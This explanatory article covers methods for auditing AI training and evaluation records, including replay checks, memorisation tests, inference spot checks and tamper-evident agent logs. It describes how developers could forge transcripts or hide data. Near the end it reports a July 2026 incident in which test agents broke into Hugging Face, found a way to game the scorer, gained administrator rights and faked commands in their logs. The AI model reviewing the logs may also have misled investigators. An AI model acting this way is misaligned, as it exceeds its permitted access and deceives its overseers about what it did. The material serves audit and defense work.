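This binary search works because the weights stay different once they have diverged. It takes three comparisons for eight checkpoints and about twenty for a million. A judge then has to repeat only the training between checkpoints 4 and 5 to learn who is right. This also protects an honest developer against a mistaken or dishonest auditor. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash during the search fails the audit.

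The rounding log gives a dishonest trainer a little influence over the resulting model. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor uses, it can find the values near a rounding boundary and choose which way each one rounds. Twenty such values in one step allow about a million combinations. However, all the resulting models come from the declared data and settings, and they differed from each other less than models trained on the same data in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that a trainer could plant a chosen behaviour this way, though they haven't ruled it out. Rounding to fewer digits removed the need for corrections in both tests but slowed training. An auditor who needs no corrections can ignore the log, which removes the trainer's influence through it.

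Exact replay is the best defense so far against data forging, since a forged batch would have to match the true gradient almost perfectly. It takes a lot of compute, because the auditor in this design repeats the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues have not adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models. In their setup, the client chose the data. If a developer used this method to audit its own model, the developer would supply the data, and the auditor would still need to examine the data's contents.

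### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* allows for slightly different results on different hardware and tries to measure the difference more sensitively. A committee of auditors replays a segment of training and gets its own final weights. It then computes the gradient on the same batch with its own weights and with the developer's, and compares the two gradients value by value.

The committee looks at how the differences are distributed instead of adding them into one distance. It checks the median difference, the 90th percentile and other points along the range, each against a separate limit. A manipulation that affects only a few weights can disappear in a single total but will stand out in the top percentiles. To set the limits, *OVIG* takes the largest differences recorded in honest training runs on several types of GPU and multiplies them by three as a safety margin.

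Its tests included Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. Most experiments trained about 25 million of those weights. The attackers skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated in lower precision or altered the input data. The committee's check caught every altered segment. The differences ranged from about 700 to more than two million times the limit.

A fifth attacker knew the limits and stayed just within them while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. With no check, this attacker changed 86 of 100 target answers in Qwen3-4B. Under *OVIG*'s limits it changed none, because the largest manipulation that could pass was too weak. A distance threshold in the style of proof-of-learning also stopped the attack when the auditor checked every step separately, but when the auditor checked segments of 2,000 steps, the attacker changed all 100 answers.

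Ordinary tests of the finished model would have missed this manipulation. In a related experiment with an image model, the attacker succeeded on all ten targets while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

None of the five attackers searched for replacement data with a matching gradient, so *OVIG* does not show that its method resists data forging. Attacks on the optimizer state are outside its scope, and limits measured for one model or type of hardware may not suit another. The design also assumes that a model owner publishes the starting weights, data, seeds and batch order before training starts, and that an outside provider does the training. In a self-run audit, the developer would fill both roles. Publishing the same commitments before training would still provide part of the protection, because the developer would have to declare its data before seeing the results.

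### How many segments should the auditor check?

Repeating a large training run can cost as much as the run itself. Cryptographic proofs of every training step would avoid the repetition but are far more expensive to produce. The practical alternative is to check a random sample of segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

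```
P = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

If a fraction f of segments is false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all k checks miss with probability (1 − f)^k. With 1% of segments false, 100 checks find at least one 63% of the time, and 300 checks do so 95% of the time. With 0.1% false, 300 checks find one only 26% of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks are as effective for a million segments as for ten thousand if the same fraction is false.

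Random checks are therefore very effective against a developer that invented its entire transcript. The false ledger described earlier, with random bits in place of the hashes of intermediate weights, would fail at the first segment. Random checks are much less effective against a small deception. If a forbidden book appears in five of 10,000 segments and the developer forges only those, 300 checks have a 14% chance of hitting one. Even if a check hits one, the auditor may not recognise the forgery, since replacing a few examples in a batch is the hardest kind to detect.

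If each check recognises a false segment only half the time, the auditor has to halve f in the formula. With 1% false segments and 300 checks, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%. Honest segments can also fail. If they do so 0.4% of the time, an honest developer has a 70% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. *OVIG* measured false-alarm rates of up to 0.43% before applying its safety margin. The auditor and developer should agree in advance on how to handle a failed segment, for example by repeating it on the original hardware in deterministic mode.

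*OVIG* relies on financial penalties to compensate for small samples. Its recommended setup for a modelled run of a million steps divides the run into 500 segments of 2,000 steps each, and the committee checks 25 segments. This adds 14.3% to the computation, but if only one segment is false, the committee has a 5% chance of finding it. The provider therefore pays a deposit and loses it if any checked segment fails.

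According to *OVIG*'s formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the penalty must rise by about $21 for each extra dollar the provider could gain by cheating. For inexpensive fine-tuning jobs, a deposit of about $500 was enough. If hiding a fact about a commercial model were worth $10 million to its developer, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million.

The sampling formula is valid only if the developer can't predict the sample, so the auditor must draw it after the developer has committed to all its checkpoints and batch lists. Otherwise the developer could record the 300 chosen segments accurately and falsify any of the others.

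*OVIG* derives the sample from the committed roots and a public random number that appears only after the commitment. If the roots alone determined the sample, the developer could keep making harmless changes to one record and recomputing the sample until it contained no false segments. With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, about one attempt in twenty would succeed, and each attempt would require only a few hashes.

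## Can saved model weights reveal which data was used?

Re-executing a few hundred segments leaves most of a long run unchecked, so an auditor needs a test that uses less compute and covers every segment. The saved checkpoints make such a test possible, because a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) combined this effect with a rule for how a developer must start and order its training. They define proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a set of weights.

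### What counts as a false transcript?

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already defined the problem in a plan for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Under its definition, a transcript is "spoofed" if its data or settings differ substantially from those of the original run. The difference in data is the number of examples someone would have to insert or delete to turn one list into the other. A spoofed transcript might describe a run that could have happened, so reproducing every step doesn't rule out spoofing.

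Unlike proof-of-learning, Shavit's definition allows for a developer that knows the true transcript and will spend more on a false one than it spent on training. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work, but pointed out that the auditor has an advantage because the developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the auditor will run. The auditor can therefore keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

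Choi and colleagues require two things of a protocol:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly have produced the same final weights.
- **Faithfulness:** if the declared data could not have produced the checkpoints, the auditor can detect it.

Without uniqueness, cheating can be trivial. A developer could claim that the finished weights are its random starting weights and that it never trained the model. Data forging also violates uniqueness when the forged batches pass the auditor's checks.

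### Deriving the run from the dataset

Developers normally choose their own random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues instead compute the seed from the dataset:

```
seed             = H( H(d1) || H(d2) || ... || H(dn) || r )
starting weights = G1(seed)
data order       = G2(seed)
```

Here d1 to dn are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. G1 and G2 are public programs that expand a seed into a long, random-looking output. An auditor who has the examples, or just their hashes, can repeat the whole calculation. The last examples in the order stay out of training and serve as the validation set, which the auditor uses for comparison. The developer therefore can't pick a convenient validation set.

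Suppose a dataset has eight documents, d3 is a chapter of a forbidden book, and the seed gives the order 6, 1, 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4. After training, the developer replaces d3 with a harmless article in the declared dataset. In an ordinary log, the developer could edit one record and recompute the hashes above it. Here, replacing d3 changes the seed, which might now give the order 2, 7, 4, 1, 8, 6, 3, 5 and completely different starting weights. The saved checkpoints still follow the old order, and the first one no longer matches the declared data.

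The developer could search for another value of r that produces the old document order. With eight documents the search would succeed, since there are only 40,320 possible orders and about 4.3 billion values of r. But twenty documents have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far more than the number of r values, and a real dataset has millions of documents. The new r would also have to reproduce the old starting weights.

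Here, the hash determines the weights from which training must start and the order in which it must use the data. In a Merkle tree log, the hash function accepts any record and has no effect on training. Setting the order by the hash also makes data harder to forge, because changing one example would reorder all the others. The developer would have to choose its false data before knowing what the weights would be when each example was used. Data that moved the weights in a chosen direction, whatever their current values, would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to make it.

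Training on a different dataset, from different starting weights, might still produce the same final weights. This happens with simple linear models, where every starting point leads to the same result. Choi and colleagues argue that it is extremely unlikely for larger neural networks. Swapping units within a hidden layer doesn't change the model's output, so a layer with eight units has 40,320 equivalent arrangements, and different starting weights would usually lead to different ones. Their argument is informal and assumes, without proof, that these arrangements lie far apart.

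### Measuring memorisation

The auditor can recompute the starting weights exactly, but needs a statistical test to see whether the later checkpoints followed the declared order. The test uses the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. For an example d and a checkpoint W, memorisation is

```
M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d
```

Suppose the average validation loss is 3.20 at checkpoint 6 and 3.18 at checkpoint 7, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.25 to 3.08. Memorisation of the passage, which is the validation average minus the passage's loss, rises by 0.15, from −0.05 to 0.10. This rise would support a developer's claim that it used the passage between these checkpoints. The subtraction matters because training also improves the model's predictions of text it has never seen.

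A single passage is weak evidence, so the auditor samples many from each segment and compares their jumps with the median jump for the whole dataset. If the declared order were unrelated to the true one, each sampled passage would have an even chance of exceeding the median. The probability that at least 70 out of 100 would exceed it by chance is about one in 25,000.

The auditor can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, because the model has seen neither. The auditor finds the jump size that 10% of validation examples fall below, and then counts how many of the segment's examples fall below the same line. If the developer skipped half the segment, at least 5% should do so. This gives an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped:

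```
skipped share  ≤  share of declared examples below the line
                  ------------------------------------------
                  share of validation examples below the line
```

If 0.5% of the declared examples fall below the line, the developer skipped at most about 5%. If 6% do, it may have skipped up to 60%. The auditor can use a high limit to decide which segments to re-execute, though it doesn't prove that anything is missing.

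### Four kinds of false transcript

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the data used between two checkpoints peaked at the second checkpoint and then faded. The pattern also appeared when they trained on the same data twice, but not when they tested the checkpoints against the data in the wrong order.

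The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training. They need four rounds of loss calculations, each on 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step. The 1.3% doesn't include re-execution, which the full protocol uses for suspicious segments and a few random ones.

Choi and colleagues then altered the transcripts in four ways:

| False transcript | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
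|---|---|---|
| Joined runs: the transcript switches to another run after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of the earlier segments stops abruptly at the join | Unusually large change in the weights at the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints: weighted averages of a real checkpoint and the final weights | No peak after the data that the developer claims to have used | None in the validation loss, which the forger can make look normal |
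| Overstated data: the developer skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The upper limit on skipped data rises | Re-execution can confirm the omission |
| Undeclared data: the developer adds 5% or 50% to one segment | No difference | Larger change in the weights, and a mismatch on re-execution |

Joining two runs lets a developer hide any data it used in the second run before the join. Interpolation disguises the join by replacing one large change in the weights with several small ones. A forger could then briefly train each interpolated checkpoint on the claimed data to add the missing signs of memorization. Choi and colleagues suggest that this extra training might be detectable as a larger change in the weights, but they did not test this.

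Overstating the training data matters when a developer claims credit for training it didn't do, such as training on safety examples. Choi and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 tests with 20 random seeds, and the upper limit separated complete segments from those missing only 5% of their data. They also used checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models with a published data order. The limit was too loose to be useful for the model with 70 million weights but worked well for those with 410 million and one billion.

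### Data that the developer never declared

An auditor can calculate a loss only for text they have. If the developer trains on a hidden document, the declared examples still produce their usual jumps, and nothing in the transcript leads the auditor to the missing text. The seed doesn't prevent this, because the developer can derive it from the declared data, follow the resulting order and still insert extra batches.

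Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a single segment. The memorisation test detected neither addition. But the weights changed more than in neighbouring segments, which indicated which segment to re-execute, and re-execution gave different weights from the developer's. Re-execution tests whether the declared data alone could produce the new checkpoint, so the auditor doesn't need to know what the hidden data was.

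The developer has several ways to avoid the telltale change in the weights. It could leave out as many declared examples as it adds hidden ones, although the auditor might then notice the omission. It could add hidden data to every segment so that none stands out, which is why the protocol always re-executes some segments at random. It could also train for a while at a lower learning rate than it reports, though Choi and colleagues leave open whether that would work without harming the model.

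A modest amount of hidden data in only a few segments would escape all these checks. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. A developer that used a forbidden book in five segments out of 10,000 would probably pass. An auditor who suspected a particular book could, without the developer's help, measure how much of it the model had memorised at every checkpoint, but a few pages would give a noisy result, and Choi and colleagues did not try this.

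They also acknowledge that small changes to the weights can go unnoticed. *OVIG* provides later evidence of this. The attacker changed 86 of 100 target answers in Qwen3-4B when there was no check, and did equally well against a memorisation test over segments of ten steps. The attacker still trained on the declared batches, so the model probably memorised them as usual. The memorisation test was *OVIG*'s own simplified version, and the full protocol would also have re-executed some segments.

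### Reconstructing data from the checkpoints

The tests so far require the developer to hand over its training data. Chang and colleagues avoid this with trajectory matching, a technique other researchers developed to compress datasets. The auditor takes two of the developer's checkpoints and a small set of artificial images. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, the auditor trains on these images and adjusts them until the training ends close to the later checkpoint. The auditor then trains three new models on the artificial images alone and measures how well they classify real ones. If the checkpoints came from honest training, the artificial images should contain more useful information about the real data.

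Chang and colleagues tested this on two standard sets of small images with three types of model. For each combination of dataset and model, they compared one honest transcript with seven forged ones. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest transcript always had the highest accuracy, 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With only 100 images, a forgery had the highest accuracy in all three tests on CIFAR-10, the simpler dataset. The method became more reliable with larger models and more complex data, but they tested no language models.

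The method is meant for disputes in which several parties claim to have trained a stolen model. The auditor compares their transcripts and accepts the one with the best score. A developer reporting on its own training submits only one transcript, and Chang and colleagues do not set a minimum score for it.

The method is good at recognising checkpoints that didn't come from real training, but a developer could also submit genuine checkpoints with a false list of training data. If it trained on ten million permitted documents and one forbidden book, then left the book off the list, its checkpoints would still lead to good artificial data. The developer would pass because the auditor never compares the checkpoints with the list.

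### Evidence from larger models

Choi and colleagues tested models with up to one billion weights and found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but it was still visible in the largest model.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a related effect in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Their test is meant to help a developer prove that someone else's product is based on the developer's model. It compares the order in which the original model saw its training examples with the probability the suspected copy gives each one. Examples from later in training tend to get slightly higher probabilities. The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes highly statistically significant when the test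 uses up to a million short passages.

They applied the test to more than 40 models that other people had made by training Pythia and OLMo models further. The original models had between 1 and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing such a strong correlation by chance was at most about one in 100 million. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a released model descends from the logged training run, even if the developer has fine-tuned it since.

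The test also exposed an apparent error in a published training record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its weights instead matched the training order of the version that still contained them, a match with a 10⁻⁶⁰ probability of occurring by chance. The discrepancy may well have been an innocent mix-up, but researchers had commonly used the model to study how training works.

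These probabilities are valid only if the training order was random and nobody adjusted it to fit the model afterwards. A dishonest developer could finish training, measure how well the model predicts a set of permitted documents, and then falsely claim a training order that produces the expected correlation. A seed derived from the dataset would prevent this, because the developer could no longer choose the order freely. Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proof-of-training-data protocol on a model of this size.

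Confidentiality may be a greater obstacle for commercial models, since Choi and colleagues' auditor needs the data, the weights and the code. They suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose testing only the part of the data that a developer is willing to disclose, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles. That test could support the claim that the run used those articles, but it would leave the rest of the data unchecked.

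### When the model generates its own training data

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. There, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are the training data. They don't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't hash them to obtain the starting weights and the data order.

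A proposed extension handles data that arrives in stages. The developer computes a new seed for each dataset and continues training from the existing weights. This suits a developer that receives a large new collection of documents every month. In reinforcement learning, however, the developer already knows the current weights when it collects the next batch. This weakens the defense against forged data, which relied on the developer choosing the data before it knew the weights. The developer could generate many attempts, keep those that push the model in a direction it wants to hide, and compute a valid seed from the selection.

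This gap matters more now than in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning extensively to teach models to reason and use tools. Regulators might also want to limit this part of training in particular. Shavit lists the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning among the facts an auditor should be able to verify, and gives the example of a rule on reinforcement learning for writing code.

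The other stages are easier to cover. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, developers commonly divide training into pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and a test based on data order can work within any stage that used shuffled data. Proof-of-training-data is therefore best suited to pretraining on a fixed collection of text. It also suits fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples if the set is large enough, but the auditor needs evidence about the model that the fine-tuning started from. *OVIG* notes that organisations typically adapt existing open models because training from scratch is often impractical, so auditors could often lack a transcript for the original model.

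For reinforcement learning, a developer could instead commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds. The auditor could then load a checkpoint, repeat some of the model's attempts at the tasks and compare them with the log. But a tiny rounding difference can change one word of an attempt, and every later word may then differ. The auditor would also have to reproduce the scores, which may be impossible if they came from human judges or a website that has since changed.

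## What can be checked about evaluation logs?

Evaluations take much less compute to repeat than training. An auditor with access to the model can give it the same 1,000 harmful requests again and count the refusals, without needing checkpoints or batch lists. But a dishonest developer can just as easily run a test many times and log only the result it likes. An auditor can't detect the missing runs from the rest of the log, because evaluations don't change the weights. Missing training would leave a mismatch between the checkpoints before and after it.

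The model in the record may also differ from the one customers use. An auditor who reads R5, the record of 940 refusals, therefore has to find out whether the developer logged every run, which model it tested, whether it fixed the questions and the scoring in advance, and whether the transcripts behind the score are complete.

### One pass in twenty runs

Many safety tests end in a pass or a fail, and the outcome can change between runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model passes a test in 30% of runs, and the developer makes 20 independent runs:

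```
P(no pass)            = 0.7^20      ≈ 0.0008
P(at least one pass)  = 1 − 0.7^20  ≈ 0.9992
```

The developer can expect about six of the 20 results to be passes. If it logs one pass and deletes the other 19 results, the logged record is still true and its inclusion proof is still valid.

The deleted runs make the logged pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the auditor wants to tell this model, which passes 30% of the time, from a safer one that passes 95% of the time. If the developer made only one run, the safer model was about 3.2 times as likely to produce the pass (0.95 divided by 0.30). If the developer made 20 runs, logged one pass and deleted the rest, either model would almost certainly have produced the same log, so the log doesn't help the auditor tell them apart.

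The developer gains much less by repeating a long test without changes. If a model has an independent 70% chance of refusing each of 1,000 requests, the best of 20 runs will typically have about 727 refusals. To get from 700 to 940 by selection, the developer would have to change something between runs, such as the wording of the requests, the model's instructions, the scoring program or the checkpoint. The auditor should therefore ask for the number of runs and the exact settings of each.

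The auditor can also rerun the test. A model that passes 30% of the time has only a 0.24% chance of passing five reruns in a row. Rerunning the test doesn't require a complete log, but the auditor needs access to the right model.

### Registering runs in advance

Medical researchers register clinical trials before they start, which makes it harder to bury unwelcome results. AI developers could register evaluations too. Before each run, the developer would send an outside party a signed entry containing hashes of the weights, the questions, the scoring program and the settings. The developer would later have to add a result or an explanation to every entry. If it registered 20 runs and reported one, the auditor would see 19 open entries.

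Evaluation runs sometimes crash even when the developer is honest, so the developer and the auditor should agree beforehand on how to treat unfinished runs. Registration is much less useful if a developer can abandon a run whenever the early answers look bad and blame a technical fault. Counting every unexplained interruption as a failure would prevent this.

Registration doesn't reveal private runs. A developer could make 20 of them, note the random seed of one that passed, and register a run with that seed. With the same software and hardware, the model might well give the same answers. To prevent this, the auditor can supply the seed after registration. The registered run then has the usual 30% chance of passing, however many private runs the developer made.

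The developer can still try several checkpoints or sets of instructions in private runs and register only the most promising. Some of this is legitimate, because developers have to test a model while they improve it. An auditor can ask for a list of these development runs but cannot confirm from the log that the list is complete.

### Which model took the test?

An evaluation log usually identifies the model by name, but one name can cover several checkpoints and many configurations. A hash of the weights is more precise, though the answers also depend on the system prompt, the sampling settings, the available tools and any filters around the model. The log should specify these too.

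A case from July 2026 shows how much the filters can matter. AI agents at OpenAI that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available at the time. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen for hacking for the test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The weights could have the same hash with or without the classifiers, so an auditor who compared only that hash would miss the difference.

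A hash in the record also doesn't prove that those weights produced the answers. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a spot check for this. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it:

```
a_j = φ( Σ w_ij · a_i )
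```

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, the a_i are the activations that feed into it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. The check uses one Merkle tree for the weights and another for the activations:

1. The developer publishes a root over the model's weights.
2. For each answer, it builds a tree over all the activations and sends the root with the answer.
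3. The auditor replies with a random number. This selects a path through the network, starting from one output unit and moving back one layer at a time to the input.
4. The developer reveals the weights and activations needed to recompute each unit on the path, with inclusion proofs.
5. The auditor recomputes those activations and accepts the answer if they all match.

The check follows a full path because two similar models often differ very little in their early layers. If it covered only one random unit, that unit could be in an early layer, and the check could miss the substitution. A full path always includes the late layers and ends at the input, which the auditor already knows.

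Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, by replacing its chat version with the base version. The average mismatch rose from about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to construct false activations that would fit the committed weights, but the mismatch never fell below 0.37 over about 3.5 million paths.

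The spot check is fast enough for routine use. On the same machine, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a system that proves the whole computation cryptographically, took 388 seconds to generate its proof. The spot check sends more data, about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the model's weights to the auditor.

In a self-run audit, the scheme assumes that the developer correctly computed the root over the weights at the end of training. The root is still useful if the developer has to use the same one for both the evaluation and the public service, because successful checks on both are then evidence that the tested model is also the deployed one. The auditor can check this without knowing how the developer trained the model.

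For this comparison, the auditor has to check answers that the developer doesn't recognise as part of an audit. Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing, in which a provider gives its users a biased model and switches to an unbiased one for the auditor. If ordinary customers can demand a check on any answer, the developer risks being caught if it makes that switch.

The spot check gives weaker protection against a developer that forges activations. The formal argument by Anchuri and colleagues covers a developer that runs another model with clearly different answers and submits that model's real activations. A more careful forger could change a single unit and compute everything after it correctly. In a layer of N units, an auditor who checks one random path has a 1/N chance of finding the altered unit. The main layers of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 units, so the auditor would need about 12,000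 paths for a 95% chance of detection. Whether the approach can protect language models against every kind of forgery is still an open problem.

### Fixing the questions and the scoring

A developer that commits to its test questions before a run can't drop the hardest ones afterwards. But it could have chosen easy questions to begin with, or trained the model on the answers. The auditor can prevent both by writing new questions and keeping them secret until the developer has fixed the model:

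1. The auditor writes the questions and publishes a hash of them.
2. The developer commits to the weights and the settings.
3. The auditor reveals the questions, and one of them runs the test.

The auditor's hash shows the developer that the auditor didn't pick the questions after studying the model. The developer commits to the model's weights before seeing the questions, so it can't have trained those weights on them. Each set of questions works only once, because the developer can train on them afterwards.

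If the test runs on the developer's server, the developer could send the questions to a safer model or have staff write the answers. The spot check would make a switch to another model risky. An auditor could avoid the problem by running the test on their own machines, but the developer would have to hand over the weights and may refuse.

The developer also needs to commit to the scoring program, and the auditor has to read that program as well as hash it. ExploitGym asks an agent to attack a program through one specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents in the July incident found a way to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.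 The log would then have contained genuine passing scores, with valid proofs, for tasks the agents had never done.

Impossible tasks can expose a faulty scorer. METR reports an estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. The benchmark's designers didn't plan this, but an auditor could include a few such tasks on purpose. A pass on any of them would mean that the agent had cheated or the scoring was wrong.

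### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its score may depend on thousands of actions, so an auditor needs to know whether the transcript includes them all. Three systems from 2026 apply tamper-evident logging to this problem.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs each action with what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran and what changed. The system links the entries in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees and writes the roots to a blockchain. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which is meant for people who run agents on their own computers. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, the kernel, which adds them to a Merkle tree. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026)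 describes a system that packs a whole run into one signed and timestamped file that others can inspect and partly replay.

All three systems detected tampering in tests that altered records they had already committed to. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone missed an edit or deletion of the last event, because no later entry depended on it, while the Merkle trees caught every case. Only the roots on the blockchain exposed a second version of the log. Zhang changed the third of five events directly in PunkGo's storage, and the event's proof no longer matched the original root. NovaFabric rejected the three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

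The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* fills an incomplete Merkle tree by duplicating the last entry. In Bitcoin, the same method allowed two different lists to have the same root. Each event in the prototype has a sequence number, so a repeated event should be easy to recognise, but only if the auditor's program checks the numbers.

Missing actions are harder to detect than altered ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent acts through a channel the recorder doesn't monitor, the log has no entry for that action. A missing batch can be detected because it breaks the link between roots, but an event left out before its batch closes leaves no trace.

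PunkGo guarantees complete logging only for actions that its rules allow and that fit the agent's resource budget. In a test with 20 actions, it logged the 15 permitted ones and none of the five that broke the rules. Zhang chose this deliberately and suggests logging rejected attempts as an option. An auditor of a safety test should insist on that option, since attempts to break the rules may be the most important part of the transcript.

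Of the three, only NovaFabric has a measured figure for completeness. It recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But across ten scenarios, it captured an average of 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario required, because it doesn't yet record some categories of events.

The systems also depend on whoever supplies their data or controls them. When an agent runs a command, it gives PunkGo the hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks their format but not whether they refer to real files, so its log contains what agents claim to have done. Zhang's threat model also excludes attackers with full administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit its storage and rebuild the tree. In NovaFabric, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that no later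 check will detect it. He has not yet had an independent party test the procedure for outside verification.

CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers, signs digests of its log files, but anyone who relies on them has to trust Amazon as the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that this trust "fails when the operator is a disputing party". A developer that logs its own safety tests administers the log, holds the key and is a party to any dispute about the results.

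### METR's investigation of OpenAI's records

After the Hugging Face incident, METR had to judge how complete real agent records were. OpenAI supplied both main sources. One was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents improvised, which METR reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning.

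Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

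For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any agent in the test that had interacted with the message board. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. A broad, mechanical search rule leaves the company less room to choose which transcripts the auditor sees.

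METR tested the new set of transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have had no matching action in the set. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts lacked small parts, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted, so METR puts the share of activity it could see at a bit over 90%.

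This cross-check is strong evidence against accidental gaps, because two sets of records described the same events. It is weaker evidence against deliberate omission, because a company that supplies both sets could remove an agent from each. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR reports no sign of redaction or removed agents. The agents also communicated in a few places that the copy of the board didn't cover, though METR's searches suggest that these held only a small minority of the messages.

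The agents were another possible source of false records. They had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain such substitutions. All the substitutions it found were small, obvious experiments. METR found no successful deletion of logs but couldn't rule it out.

Early commitments would have helped with only some of this. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but says the agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running it by 19 July. If an outside party had received a root every hour, METR could have checked whether anyone later changed the older messages. The roots would not have exposed the substituted commands, because those were already false when they entered the transcripts.

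Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time, and METR can't rule out that it gave a deliberately misleading account. METR took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

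METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour. OpenAI's security measures and the quality of its own investigation were outside the scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, which would also cover whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

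## Do zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware remove the need to trust the developer?

METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. An auditor who re-runs training can check the computation independently, but needs the weights and the data, which most developers want to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware both offer evidence about a computation without revealing either. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove mathematically that a program produced a certain result, while secure hardware uses a chip that signs a statement of which program ran.

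### What a proof of training proves

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret values behind it. In a proof of training, the developer publishes a commitment c_D to its dataset, a commitment c_W to the finished weights, and the training algorithm, Train. It then proves that it knows a dataset D, weights W and random choices r such that

```
Commit(D) = c_D
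Commit(W) = c_W
W = Train(D, r)
```

The auditor sees c_D, c_W and the algorithm, but not D, W or r. A hash tree can establish the first two lines but not the third. A developer that logged a plausible but false list of batches couldn't produce a valid proof, because training on those batches wouldn't result in its weights.

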